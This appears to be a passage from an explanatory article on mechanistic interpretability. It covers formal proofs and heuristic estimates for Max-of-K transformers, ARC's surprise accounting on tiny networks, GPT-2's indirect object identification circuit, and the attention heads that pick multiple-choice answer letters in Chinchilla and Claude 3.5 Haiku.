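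Multiplying out is easy with 64 numbers. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has ten billion pairs, and beyond the first layer the vectors depend on whole texts, so there are too many possible vectors to list.

The residue is also not entirely random. In the main network, the bound on its effect is about four standard deviations worse than it would be for random noise with similar statistics. One likely reason is that the largest number in a random list is usually large, so training put less pressure on the network to handle small maximums well.

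Gross and colleagues could not shorten the part of the proof about copying either. They knew that the head's OV matrices copy the number, but they could not explain how the matrices pass 64 different numbers through a vector with 32 entries without mixing them up.

A low guarantee may therefore mean that the explanation is wrong, or that it is right but hard to prove. Comparing networks under the same strategy helps to separate these causes. Networks whose score matrices were closer to rank one tended to have tighter bounds. For the simplest version of the proof, this explained about 40 percent of the variation between networks. So the bound gives some information about faithfulness, but a bound of 0.3 does not mean that the explanation is 70 percent wrong.

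### Inputs that break the explanation

A Max-of-K network gets some lists wrong. In a list with one 63 and n copies of 62, the margin formula with the average step in score gives the 63 a weight of 3.4 / (3.4 + n). If copying is equally strong for both numbers, the network outputs 63 only when this weight is more than half. The weight is 0.53 with three copies of 62, which is just enough for a list of four. It falls to 0.46 with four copies and 0.15 with 19, so the network outputs 62 instead. A network trained on longer lists may learn larger steps, but no fixed step is enough at every length.

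The explanation "it attends to the largest number and copies it" predicts that the model will answer correctly on all these lists. A slightly longer explanation that includes the factor of 3.4 predicts the failure. Random lists almost never look like this, so the failure barely affects average accuracy, and training puts almost no pressure on the model to correct it.

This suggests proving something about typical inputs only, and bounding the chance of the others. For a given maximum M and last number, a wrong answer t can beat M only if a sum Σ_j f(x_j) is positive, where f(x_j) depends on the number at one position (plus an allowance for the small position terms). The numbers in a random list are independent, so a standard result, the Chernoff bound, applies. For any λ > 0,

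P(Σ_j f(x_j) > 0) ≤ Π_j E[exp(λ f(x_j))]

A computer searches for the λ that makes the right-hand side smallest. Summing these minimums over all wrong answers and all maximums, weighted by how often each occurs, gives an upper bound on the error rate. The method suits long lists, where a proof cannot go through the bad cases one by one. It would be much harder to apply to language, because it requires independent tokens and the words in a sentence depend on one another.

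### Estimates in place of guarantees

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the Max-of-K work, concluded that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) explains that a proof must account for every way the parts of a network could interact, including interactions incidental to its behaviour. It is also hard to prove that structure is absent. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros, though the digits show no pattern and everybody expects it to be true.

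ARC's alternative, which it calls a heuristic explanation, is a best guess that assumes there is no structure except what someone has pointed out. For π, the guess is that the digits behave as if random, so each digit has a one-tenth chance of appearing in a given place. Unlike a proof, a heuristic explanation can turn out to be wrong when someone finds more structure.

Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, tried this on a Max-of-K network with lists of ten different numbers. Wu's method follows the network's computation step by step. It works out the distributions of the attention scores for the largest number and for the others, then those of the attention weights, the logits and finally the probability of the right answer. Where two quantities might be related in an unknown way, it treats them as independent. It stores each distribution as ten averages, one for each tenth of the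 values.

The estimate of the average probability that the network gives to the right answer was 0.99992, and the true figure was 0.99990. For comparison, the cubic proof by Gross and colleagues guarantees 0.914 for lists of ten. The two tests differ somewhat, since Wu's lists contain no repeated numbers, which excludes cases like the run of 62s.

An estimate close to 1 is also easy to get right for an almost perfect network, so Wu made 100 worse networks by adding random noise to the parameters. The estimates for these networks were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. Storing the distributions more finely consistently lowered the estimates. Assuming independence evidently works well here, but it introduces some bias.

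### What counts as full understanding

ARC later turned this into a definition in *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks with an accompanying essay. Under this definition, explaining a network means producing a mechanistic estimate of its loss, the quantity that training minimises, though in practice ARC mostly estimates accuracy. An estimate is mechanistic if it is deduced from the network's structure. Running the network on a thousand random inputs and counting the right answers gives an inductive estimate, which shows that the network is accurate without explaining why.

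ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the difference between sampling and mechanistic estimation with a network that outputs either 0 or 1. Suppose that the known structure of the network gives no reason to expect an average output other than 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested, out of 2^n possible inputs. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1, but a mechanistic estimator has to give 100/2^n, because no known structure connects those 100 inputs to the rest.

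A mechanistic estimate still has to match sampling, which is hard. ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, about the same size as the network, that allows a mechanistic estimate with no more squared error than sampling gets in the same computing time. An explanation could pass this test just by containing the answer, so ARC requires it to work for a family of questions about the network, with the question chosen at random.

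The practical motive is estimating the probability of rare failures. Suppose a disaster needs three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need around 10^18 runs to see one disaster. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

ARC's second test, surprise accounting, is stricter. It measures in bits how much about the network remains a coincidence:

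total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term counts the facts in the explanation that happened to hold by chance, and a fact that had an even chance of holding adds one bit. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is once the explanation is known. The two terms correspond to the length of a proof and the looseness of its bound, but they can be added because they have the same unit.

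ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, which outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs. With no explanation, this counts as 256 coincidences of one bit each. The last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs. Stating this fact takes 1 bit and leaves 256 × log2(4/3) ≈ 106 bits unexplained, for a total of about 107. The bottom half of the circuit is also the exact negation of the top half, so the OR of the two is always TRUE. Checking that the gates match takes 22 more bits and leaves nothing to explain, so the total drops to 23.

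ARC calls an understanding full when the total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. At that point there is no reason to expect a better explanation. Under this definition, if a network has memorised a table, the table is an acceptable explanation because nothing shorter exists.

The weak point is the choice of alternatives. The OR gate counts as one bit only because AND is the only alternative considered. Nobody has yet found a principled way to choose the alternatives, so the totals are partly a matter of convention.

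By this measure, even Max-of-K may not be fully understood. Wu did not do the full accounting, but strongly suspected that the explanation would take more bits than the network's parameters allow.

### Ten parameters, 32 parameters and 432

The networks in AlgZoo have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The ones ARC has studied most must output the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They are recurrent networks, an older design without attention. They read one number at a time and update a small set of neurons after each.

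The smallest worked example has two neurons, ten parameters and two input numbers, x_0 and x_1. With two numbers the second-largest is just the smaller one. The network is wrong about once in 13,000 tries, and ARC explained why as follows:

1. Rescale the neurons, so that the weights on the input become +1 and −1. This changes nothing about the network's behaviour and costs no surprise.
2. Check the signs of all ten parameters, and whether each of the four weights between neurons is larger or smaller than 1 in size. This costs 14 bits.
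3. It follows that the difference between the two logits is a_0 x_0 − a_1 x_1, with positive coefficients that take different values in six wedge-shaped regions of the plane. This is pure deduction, so it is free.
4. In four of the regions, check which coefficient is larger. This costs 4 bits and shows that the network makes no mistakes there.
5. The other two regions contain the line x_0 = x_1, where the right answer switches. Here the coefficients have to be equal, and they are, to about one part in 2^11. Two matches of 11 bits each cost 22 bits.

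The total is 40 bits. The small mismatch in the last step tilts the network's dividing line slightly away from x_0 = x_1, and the network gets the inputs between the two lines wrong. These make up 1 in 2π × 2^11 inputs, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs for the same precision. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation that went into the network, and so counts it as fully understood. The analysis also led to a version with weights of +1 and −1 that makes no errors.

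Checking regions one at a time quickly becomes impractical because their number grows exponentially with sequence length. For a 32-parameter network that reads three numbers and is 98.5 percent accurate, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. The resulting estimate is about as efficient as sampling, and ARC thinks it "more-or-less" understands this network.

The next model has 16 neurons and 432 parameters, reads ten numbers and is 95.3 percent accurate. ARC found that one neuron roughly tracks the largest number so far, apart from the latest input. Several others hold the largest number with one particular input left out, minus the most recent input. This is useful because when the largest number is left out, the largest remaining number is the second-largest overall. ARC used the same idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is 99 percent accurate.

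But most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have dense connections, and ARC could not match them to parts of the hand-built one. It also could not track the errors in its approximations. ARC does not count the network as understood without an estimate of the accuracy, and it would regard an estimate that matched sampling as a major breakthrough.

It posed this as an open challenge, and several readers responded on the forum LessWrong, under the heading *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model :)*. One described four of the neurons with a linear formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. Another found that removing almost any neuron badly hurt accuracy, and that the network stores the answer differently depending on whether the largest or second-largest number came first. A third described the readout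 as a spiral, in which the angle of the neurons' state gives the position of the second-largest number.

These are real discoveries about the network, and in most of interpretability they would count as an explanation. The spiral account drew a request to turn it into an accuracy estimate by deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. A later attempt identified which neurons are active at each step, which makes the rest of the computation linear and therefore easy to analyse. The person who posted it was unsure whether it did what was asked.

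AlgZoo also contains transformers, but ARC's essay analyzes only the three recurrent networks. The collection therefore provides evidence about how hard full understanding is in general, but little evidence about attention. Wu's work on Max-of-K is still the closest thing to a test of ARC's standard on a transformer.

### Whether large models have to wait for small ones

ARC argues that understanding its tiny networks is "practically a prerequisite" for the more ambitious kind of interpretability, which aims to understand large language models completely. ARC reasons that language models can easily do the same tasks. This does not quite follow, since a language model might find the second-largest number in a different way that is easier to explain. The argument is stronger as a point about methods. If nobody has a method that can account for 432 parameters, it is hard to see how one could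 account for billions.

ARC itself expects to get there by a different route, with algorithms that find explanations automatically. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports the first method to beat sampling on a broad class of networks, wide MLPs with random weights. The method estimates a network's average output more accurately than sampling does, without running the network. ARC compares these untrained networks to the base case of a proof by induction, and expects the step to trained networks to be much harder. ARC has since opened a public contest to improve on the method, again for random networks.

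In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, divides the organization's plan into two bets. The first is that every computation has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which he thinks is less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes ARC's researchers obsolete. For now, nobody can predict how often GPT-5.6 will solve random mathematics problems without running it.

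ARC expects that even a successful explanation of a large network might be as long as the network itself and just as unreadable to a person. An algorithm would use it to produce the estimates. It would therefore lack the main attraction of a single-token explanation such as "it attends to this token and copies it", which is that a person can understand it.

The usual reply to ARC is that a single behaviour can have a simple explanation even if the network as a whole does not. Some evidence for this comes from models much larger than ARC's. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) reports that in six language models, from GPT-2 small to versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, one direction in the model's activity controls whether verbs are singular or plural. Reversing that direction switches grammatical number throughout the text the model writes. This is a simple and useful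 fact about networks nobody fully understands, but by ARC's standard it is only part of an explanation, because it does not by itself account for how the model finds the verb's subject or predict how often it will get the agreement wrong.

Max-of-K also gives the reply some support. The network has 8,320 parameters, almost 20 times as many as the one ARC could not fully explain, yet one sentence describes what it does, and a proof based on that sentence guarantees most of its accuracy. So the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain. It seems to matter more whether the task has a solution that depends on one token, and whether training found that solution.

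ARC's results are thus a strong reason to doubt that anyone will fully understand a frontier model soon, but a much weaker reason to doubt that some of its behaviours have short explanations. Short explanations are hard to prove sufficient. In Max-of-K, the explanation leaves out only a direct path and some small residues, and even these took a lot of work to rule out. In a large language model, a short explanation would leave out nearly the whole network, and ablation on a sample of prompts would not turn up the equivalent of an input with a long run of 62s and a single 63.

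## Tracing how GPT-2 picks out a name

Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". The answer already appears in the text, so the last step can be simple. A head attends to "Mary" and copies it. Choosing which name to copy is harder, because the head has to attend to the one of the two names that isn't repeated.

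Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how the model does this. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name. This difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3 percent of them.

A three-step rule solves the task: find all the names, discard any name that appears twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 of the model's 144 heads carry out this rule, and they sort those 26 into seven categories.

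### The route to "Mary"

"Interpretability in the Wild" works backwards from the output with path patching, which is activation patching limited to the direct path from one head to a chosen target, such as the final logits or the queries of a later head. The patched-in activations come from prompts with three unrelated names. If the logit difference drops, that path carried something the model needs.

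In the order in which the information flows, the circuit works like this:

1. At the second "John", three duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John". Four induction heads attend to the word after it, "went", using information that two previous-token heads wrote there. Both groups write down where the first "John" was.
2. At the last word, "to", four inhibition heads attend to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51, and copy this information to the last position.
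3. There it enters the queries of three name-mover heads and lowers their attention to both occurrences of "John". The name movers attend mostly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and raise its logit.

To check that name movers copy the name they attend to, Wang and colleagues took the vector at a name's position after the first MLP, multiplied it by a head's OV matrices and converted the result to logits. The original name was among the top five tokens more than 95 percent of the time for each of the three name movers, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

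Two negative name movers also attend to the right name, but they lower its logit. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging protects the model from confident mistakes. The remaining eight heads are backup name movers, which matter mainly when the name movers are missing.

### What the inhibition heads copy

The inhibition heads attend to "John", and someone who saw only that might expect the model to say "John". What they copy from this position is mostly a pointer to another position. Wang and colleagues separated two signals in their output, one for which name is repeated and one for where it first appeared. They patched in outputs from prompts in which one or both signals were different, and found that

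logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Each variable is 1 for the original signal and −1 for a signal that points to the other name. The name variable is 0 for an unrelated name. With both signals inverted, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16, so the model chose "John" about as firmly as it had originally chosen "Mary". The position signal has more than twice the effect of the name signal. It also seems to be relative, since the logit difference hardly changed when Wang and colleagues added words to the start of the sentences.

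This explains the name movers' selection fairly well, but Wang and colleagues did not work out why the inhibition heads attend to the second "John". They also left every MLP running. Knocking out any single MLP after the first had little effect, but knocking out all of them lowered the logit difference to −1.1. So the 26 heads depend on other parts of the network whose role nobody had described.

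### Three tests of the circuit

To test the circuit's faithfulness, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over prompts with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87 percent of the model's performance.

A simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup or negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model. By this test alone it would be the better explanation, probably because it omits the two heads that work against the right answer.

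Completeness is a harder test. It removes the same set of heads K from the circuit C and from the full model M, and compares the average logit differences F:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

If the circuit contains everything the model uses, removing any set of its heads from both the circuit and the full model should leave their logit differences close to each other. The differences stayed close when Wang and colleagues removed heads at random or one category at a time. But when they searched for the sets that produced the largest gaps, they found one with a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the intact model's logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several categories, and Wang and colleagues could not explain what the sets had in common.

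The minimality test requires each head to make a difference in at least one situation. Removing all four inhibition heads left the circuit with a logit difference of 0.24, and restoring one raised it to 1.01. With the name movers and negative name movers removed, restoring one of the weakest backup heads raised it only from 0.41 to 0.45. Every head passed, but the threshold was just 1 percent of the model's logit difference.

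### The heads that take over

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers in the full model, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent, though they had expected the task to fail. *MURANO* (2026), which presents software for such experiments, reports a slight rise, from 3.484 to 3.520. The heads that best fit the description "attends to Mary and copies it" are therefore not necessary for the answer.

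Wang and colleagues found eight other heads that contributed more after the knockout. Four behave much like name movers, and two attend equally to both names and copy both. Of the remaining two, one attends more to the first "John" and the other to the second. The negative name movers changed too, and one began to help. Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network.

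On this account the backup heads start doing something new when the name movers disappear. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such heads do nothing new. Instead of deleting a signal, they varied its strength λ, where 1 is the normal signal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the opposite signal. They propose that a later component contributes

E(λ) = own + γλ

A head with own = 0.5 and γ = −0.5 contributes 0 in the normal model and 0.5 once the signal is gone. It follows the same rule in both cases, even though it looks like a backup switching on. Ahmad and colleagues could test ten heads in the name task, and seven followed the rule, all with a negative γ. Most of their evidence comes from true-or-false questions in four larger models, where lines fitted at three strengths predicted the response at other strengths fairly well. If they are right, a circuit that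 includes only the name movers is incomplete even without ablation.

A third kind of test measures which heads determine the choice between the two names. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) paired each prompt with one that repeats the other name, so that the right answer changes. They then replaced heads' outputs at the last position with those from the paired prompt. No single head in GPT-2 small changed the answer on more than 7.3 percent of prompts, and the best pair changed it on 46.6 percent. The smallest set to pass 90 percent was three of the four inhibition heads, so a few heads do determine the answer, but these heads attend to "John".

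### When both names appear twice

The three-step rule gives no answer when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues made harder prompts of this kind by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle. The wrong name then scored higher 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. When they added another "John" instead, the error rate was only 0.4 percent. The effect of repetition is therefore consistent with the circuit, but the model still chooses correctly on most prompts where the rule should fail.

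Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit on such prompts as well as the model. These are the logit differences:

| Occurrences of the right name | Full model | Circuit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 |

On the harder prompts, the circuit does better than the full model. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers test circuits. The original circuit includes only the path from the second "John" into the duplicate-token heads, and the test knocks out the paths from all other words. The heads therefore cannot detect that "Mary" is also repeated, so the circuit always discards "John". One of the inhibition heads attends about equally to the two names in the full model, but more than twice as much to "John" as to "Mary" in the circuit.

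Nainani and colleagues searched for a circuit that matches the full model on these prompts and found the same 26 heads, with ten more connections from the second "Mary". This circuit reached 77 percent of the model's logit difference. For prompts with three occurrences of "Mary", a circuit with twenty extra connections reached 78 percent. The parts of the circuit generalise better than the rule meant to summarise them.

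They also found that when two names are repeated, their order may affect which one the model chooses. Its logit difference was 2.83 when the right name came first in the sentence and 1.20 when it came second. One of the previous-token heads attends much more to whichever name comes first, which the three-step rule would not predict.

### The model's mistakes

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-2 small also makes mistakes on ordinary prompts, 884 in 100,000. The published circuit gave the same answer as the model 99.5 percent of the time when the model was right, but only 15.2 percent of the time when it was wrong. Because the mistakes are so rare, an average over all prompts hides this gap almost completely.

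Zhang and colleagues then added 63 head-position pairs to the circuit. On new prompts, the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14 to 75 percent, while its agreement with the model's correct answers fell by 0.4 percentage points. The 137 newly reproduced errors often depended on the object that John gives away, such as a bone. Replacing what the added heads read at the object's position with what they would read for "snack" restored the right name in 107 cases.

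The object mostly acted by changing the signal that the inhibition heads send to the name movers. The explanation "the model attends to the name that isn't repeated" predicts none of these errors. They are GPT-2's counterpart to the lists of 62s that a Max-of-K network fails on, except that researchers found them by examining the model's failures rather than by deriving them from the explanation.

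### Two heads that can do the task

GPT-2 small learned its circuit while learning to predict all kinds of text. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained tiny models only on a symbolic version of this task. Each input is two different names followed by one of them again, between a start marker and an end marker. For "John Mary John", the answer is "Mary". With six names, there are 60 possible sequences.

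A one-layer model with one head gives each of the two names a probability of about one half. With two heads and no more parameters, it gets all 60 sequences right. One head, the sum head, attends to the first two names and raises both logits. The other, the difference head, raises the right name's logit and lowers the wrong one's. For example, if the sum head adds 3 to both logits, and the difference head adds 2 to the right name's and subtracts 2 from the wrong one's, the totals are 5 and 1.

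How the difference head does this is less clear than Adhikari suggests, because in a one-layer model a name's score depends only on that name and its position. A later "John" therefore cannot change how the head divides its attention between the first "John" and "Mary". Adhikari infers that the head finds the unrepeated name from attention maps averaged over prompts, in which the head attends to that name and to the third name.

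The averages can still come out this way. Suppose that "Mary" always gets ten times the weight of "John", and that standing in third place multiplies a name's weight by five:

| Sequence | Weight on 1st name | Weight on 2nd name | Weight on 3rd name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| John Mary John | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| John Mary Mary | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.82 |

The unrepeated name gets 0.32 on average, and the first occurrence of the repeated name gets 0.11, although the head never detects a repetition. Attending to the third name and subtracting it would be a simpler way to solve the task, since John + Mary − John = Mary. When Adhikari gave all the names the same vector, the difference head did attend mainly to the third position.

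On either account, no head has to pick out the answer and copy it. The smallest known solution to the task therefore has no single-token explanation, but the last step of GPT-2's much longer solution does.

### Whether GPT-2 needs the rest

Adhikari suggests that circuits in large models may be overly complex because those models learn many tasks at once. The tiny model is weak evidence for this because its task is much easier. The names always appear in the same three positions, and every training batch contained all 60 sequences, so none were left for testing. GPT-2 has to find names anywhere in a text and work out that a name should come next. Its duplicate-token and induction heads also do the same jobs on random tokens, so they aren't specific to this task.

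Better evidence comes from models that learned from the same text. He and colleagues examined ten training runs of Pythia-160m, a model slightly larger than GPT-2 small. The runs differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. All ten reached between 91 and 99 percent accuracy on the name task. He and colleagues counted how many heads they had to swap at the last position to change the answer on more than 90 percent of prompts. Two runs needed one head, four needed two heads, three needed three heads, and in the remaining run the smallest set they found had five.

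All ten models were under the same pressure to learn many tasks, so that cannot explain why one uses five heads and another uses one. Some of the complexity seems to be an accident of training. Complexity can also grow after the model has learned the task. In the run that He and colleagues followed most closely, the best single head could at one point change the answer on 93 percent of prompts. By the end of training, this had fallen to 29 percent, while accuracy stayed between 94 and 100 percent.

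These counts support Adhikari's inference only for the end of the route, because they cover only heads at the last position. They don't show how many heads a model needs to detect the repeated name. Retraining GPT-2 itself to use fewer connections is a more direct test.

### Argument names in Python

A second circuit comes from a much smaller model with four layers of eight heads and no MLPs, trained on ordinary text and Python code. A Python function's docstring is a note that describes its arguments, usually in the order the definition lists them. If a function takes the arguments "load, size, files, last" and the docstring has just described "size", the next name should be "files".

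The researchers who traced the circuit in 2023 found another long route that ends in copying:

1. At the end of the text, an induction head attends to "size" in the docstring and copies it to the last position.
2. In the function's definition, two heads pass "size" along to the position of "files", so the vector there also records which argument came before.
3. Two argument-mover heads match these two pieces of information, attend to "files" and copy it.

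The match is loose. The argument movers attend to the right argument only about twice as much as to the others. The researchers estimate that the circuit recovers up to half of the model's performance. Eight heads alone gave the right argument 42 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for the full model and 17 percent for chance. Removing two particular heads from the full model raised its accuracy to 72 percent, so some of its heads make the right answer less likely.

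Even a small model trained on general text is evidently messy. The induction head in step 1 is also one of the two heads in step 2, where it attends to the preceding words instead. Which job it does depends partly on the token it starts from. The model can also do the task in at least one other way, by giving the third argument on the third line. To study the matching route alone, the researchers had to add arguments to the definition so that counting lines would give the wrong answer.

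Zhang and colleagues tested this circuit on similar prompts. It matched 77 percent of the model's right answers and 36 percent of its errors. The model is wrong on 35 percent of these prompts, so an explanation that covers only its right answers leaves out about a third of its answers. In the name task, errors are so rare that a circuit can miss most of them and still match the model on almost every prompt.

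## Multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers have tried single-token explanations in large models mainly on multiple-choice questions. The answer is a letter that already appears in the prompt, so a head can attend to the right option and copy its label. As with the two names in GPT-2, copying is easier than choosing what to copy. Choosing the option can be much harder than choosing between "Mary" and "John", because it may take knowledge of sociology or accounting that the prompt doesn't contain.

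Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. They took questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, on six topics where Chinchilla does well. Each prompt gave a question and four options labelled (A) to (D), and ended with "Answer: (" so that the next token would be a bare letter.

Answering a multiple-choice question requires knowing the answer and matching it to its letter, and smaller versions of Chinchilla lacked the second ability. The 70-billion-parameter model chose the right letter 68 percent of the time. A 7-billion-parameter version did so 26 percent of the time, barely better than guessing, but got 32 percent when the researchers scored it on the text of the answers instead of the letters. It seems to have had some of the knowledge without being able to turn it into a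 letter. On artificial questions that only asked which option matched a given string, only the largest model beat chance. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that multiple-choice questions were rare in the training data, and much smaller models released since then can handle the format.

### The components that write the letter

Because the final vector is a sum, researchers can calculate how much each head and MLP adds directly to the logit of each letter. Lieberum and colleagues took a component's contribution to the correct letter and subtracted its average contribution to all four. Suppose the answer is B, and a head adds 2.0 to the logit of B and 0.4 to each of the others. The average is 0.8, so the head's net effect is 1.2. A component that raises all four letters equally has a net effect of zero, even though it helps the model answer with a letter rather than another token.

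Chinchilla has 5,120 heads and 80 MLPs. Just 32 heads and 13 MLPs supplied 80 percent of the total positive effect, averaged over 128 prompts. Lieberum and colleagues ran the model on one prompt while patching in the outputs of these 45 components from another prompt. This recovered most of the model's accuracy on the second prompt's answer.

So less than 1 percent of the components write most of the answer. But the patched outputs depend on what earlier layers fed into them, so the experiment doesn't show where the model computed the answer.

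The 32 heads fall roughly into four groups:

- Correct-letter heads attend from the last position to the label of the right option.
- Single-letter heads attend mostly to one fixed letter, whichever answer is right.
- Uniform heads spread their attention over all four letters.
- Amplification heads attend to the last few tokens, and probably strengthen a signal that is already there.

Only the correct-letter heads fit the single-token explanation. One of them, head 62 in layer 40, had the largest direct effect of any component. Most of the 13 MLPs favour one or two particular letters. Together, components like these might still help pick the right answer, but none does so by finding the right option and copying its label.

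Patching components one at a time gave less clear results. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller effects once later layers had responded to the change. When the right answer was B, almost all 45 components seemed to make that answer less likely. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that other components were compensating, like the backup heads in GPT-2, but they had no firm explanation for either result.

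*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord et al., 2025) also traced the choice of letter to attention in a few middle layers. As in Chinchilla, the effect was concentrated in a few heads. In a model with 32 heads per layer, only one to four heads in each layer added much to the logit of any answer letter, while the MLPs raised the logits of all the letters together.

### Why the label can't show which answer is right

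A model like Chinchilla processes text from left to right, and each label comes before the text of its option, so the vector at "B" contains nothing about the content of option B. It can encode the letter, its place in the list and perhaps whether option A seemed correct. The last label is a partial exception, because a model that had already ruled out A, B and C could mark D as correct by elimination. In general, a head that attends to the correct label has to select it using information in its query, which the head computes at the last position.

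Lieberum and colleagues traced part of the query to heads they called content gatherers. This gives a route with two selections:

1. A content gatherer attends from the last position to the end of the right option's text, and copies information from there to the last position.
2. A correct-letter head uses this information in its query and attends to the matching label.
3. It copies the letter. A diffuse set of MLPs has already strengthened the letter's identity at the label's position.

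The most important content gatherer is head 18 in layer 24. It has little direct effect on the letters but a large indirect effect, because it changes where the correct-letter heads attend.

The model has to do most of what a person would call answering the question by the end of the first step, and Lieberum and colleagues explained this part least. They did not find out how the content gatherers' queries form, or how the model condenses an option's text into its last token. They speculated that the query is a compressed version of the question, which matches whichever option resembles it most. Sometimes a content gatherer splits its attention between two options, which could reflect uncertainty about the answer.

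### Queries and keys in three dimensions

The correct-letter heads themselves were easier to simplify. Lieberum and colleagues collected their queries at the last position and their keys at the labels, from 1,024 prompts, and subtracted the averages. Writing q̄ and k̄ for the averages, and δq and δk for what remains, the score is

q · k = q̄ · k̄ + δq · k̄ + q̄ · δk + δq · δk

Only the last term carried much information about which answer was right, which fits the limits on what a label can encode. If the keys alone marked the right answer, the third term would carry that information.

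Three dimensions account for about 65 to 80 percent of the variance in the remainders. In this three-dimensional space, the keys form four clusters, one per label, at the corners of a tetrahedron. The queries for questions with the answer C point towards the corner for C, though they are more scattered than the keys. The heads performed just as well on ordinary prompts when the researchers replaced the full queries and keys with their three-dimensional versions.

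This suggested that the query encodes "third item" and the key at C matches it. Lieberum and colleagues tested this by changing the format. Replacing the line breaks between options with other separators, or deleting the introductory sentence, made little difference. But when random capitals such as O, E, B and P replaced A, B, C and D, the simplified attention recovered only a third to a half of the loss, which is higher when the model gives the right letter a lower probability. With the labels 1 to 4, the model did poorly at the task and the correct-letter heads seemed to contribute nothing.

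A rule about the third item in a list should work for any labels, but the heads evidently also use something more specific to A, B, C and D. With unfamiliar labels, the queries and keys still pointed in roughly the usual directions but were shorter.

The margin formula shows why the lengths of the query and keys matter. In an ideal tetrahedron, a query that is aligned with the right corner and scores 3 there scores −1 at each of the other three. The margin is 4, and the right label gets 95 percent of the attention that goes to the four labels. If the query and keys are half as long, the scores shrink to 0.75 and −0.25, the margin falls to 1, and the right label's share drops to 48 percent. So a head can follow the same rule on two kinds of prompt but concentrate its attention on a single token in only one of them.

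*Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) later found similar behaviour in Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about images. It identifies four "copy" heads and reports that how strongly they favour one option over the others varies with the set of labels.

Lieberum and colleagues also tried writing a correct-letter head as a short computer program. It finds each label's number in the list, finds the correct item's number, attends to the label whose number matches, and raises that letter's logit. They considered the program accurate only to a first approximation, and expected it to be a poor guide to odd cases such as options labelled 1, 2, C and D. A larger limitation is that the program reads the correct item's number from the residual stream at the last position, so even a perfect version would not explain how the model works out which item is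 correct.

### Breaking an attention score into features

The early analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku left selection unexplained on multiple-choice questions, as it had on the Aunt Sally prompt. Asked what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, the model answers "B", but the analysis traced this answer only as far as the "B" in the prompt. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues wrote of the choice between options, "All of the interesting logic is involved in this choice!"

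Kamath and colleagues developed QK attribution to explain such choices. It relies on sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that researchers train to rewrite a vector from the residual stream as a sum of a few features. Suppose the vector at the current position is Σ_m a_m f_m + r, and the vector at an earlier position is Σ_n b_n g_n + r′. Here f_m and g_n are the directions of the features, a_m and b_n are how active they are, and r and r′ contain a constant bias and whatever the features miss. If W_QK is the product of W_Q (transposed) and W_K, then, leaving out the division by √d,

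score = Σ_m Σ_n a_m b_n (f_mᵀ W_QK g_n) + terms containing r or r′

Each term in the double sum is the contribution of one query feature paired with one key feature. A researcher can sort the terms by size to find the largest.

For the question about the war, a fairly small group of heads carried the information about option B. On the key side, the feature that mattered was "correct answer", which was active on the tokens of the 1945 option. It interacted with a query-side feature that Luger and colleagues describe as "about to say an answer to a multiple choice question". It also interacted with the constant bias on the query side, so these heads have some tendency to attend to correct answers in any context.

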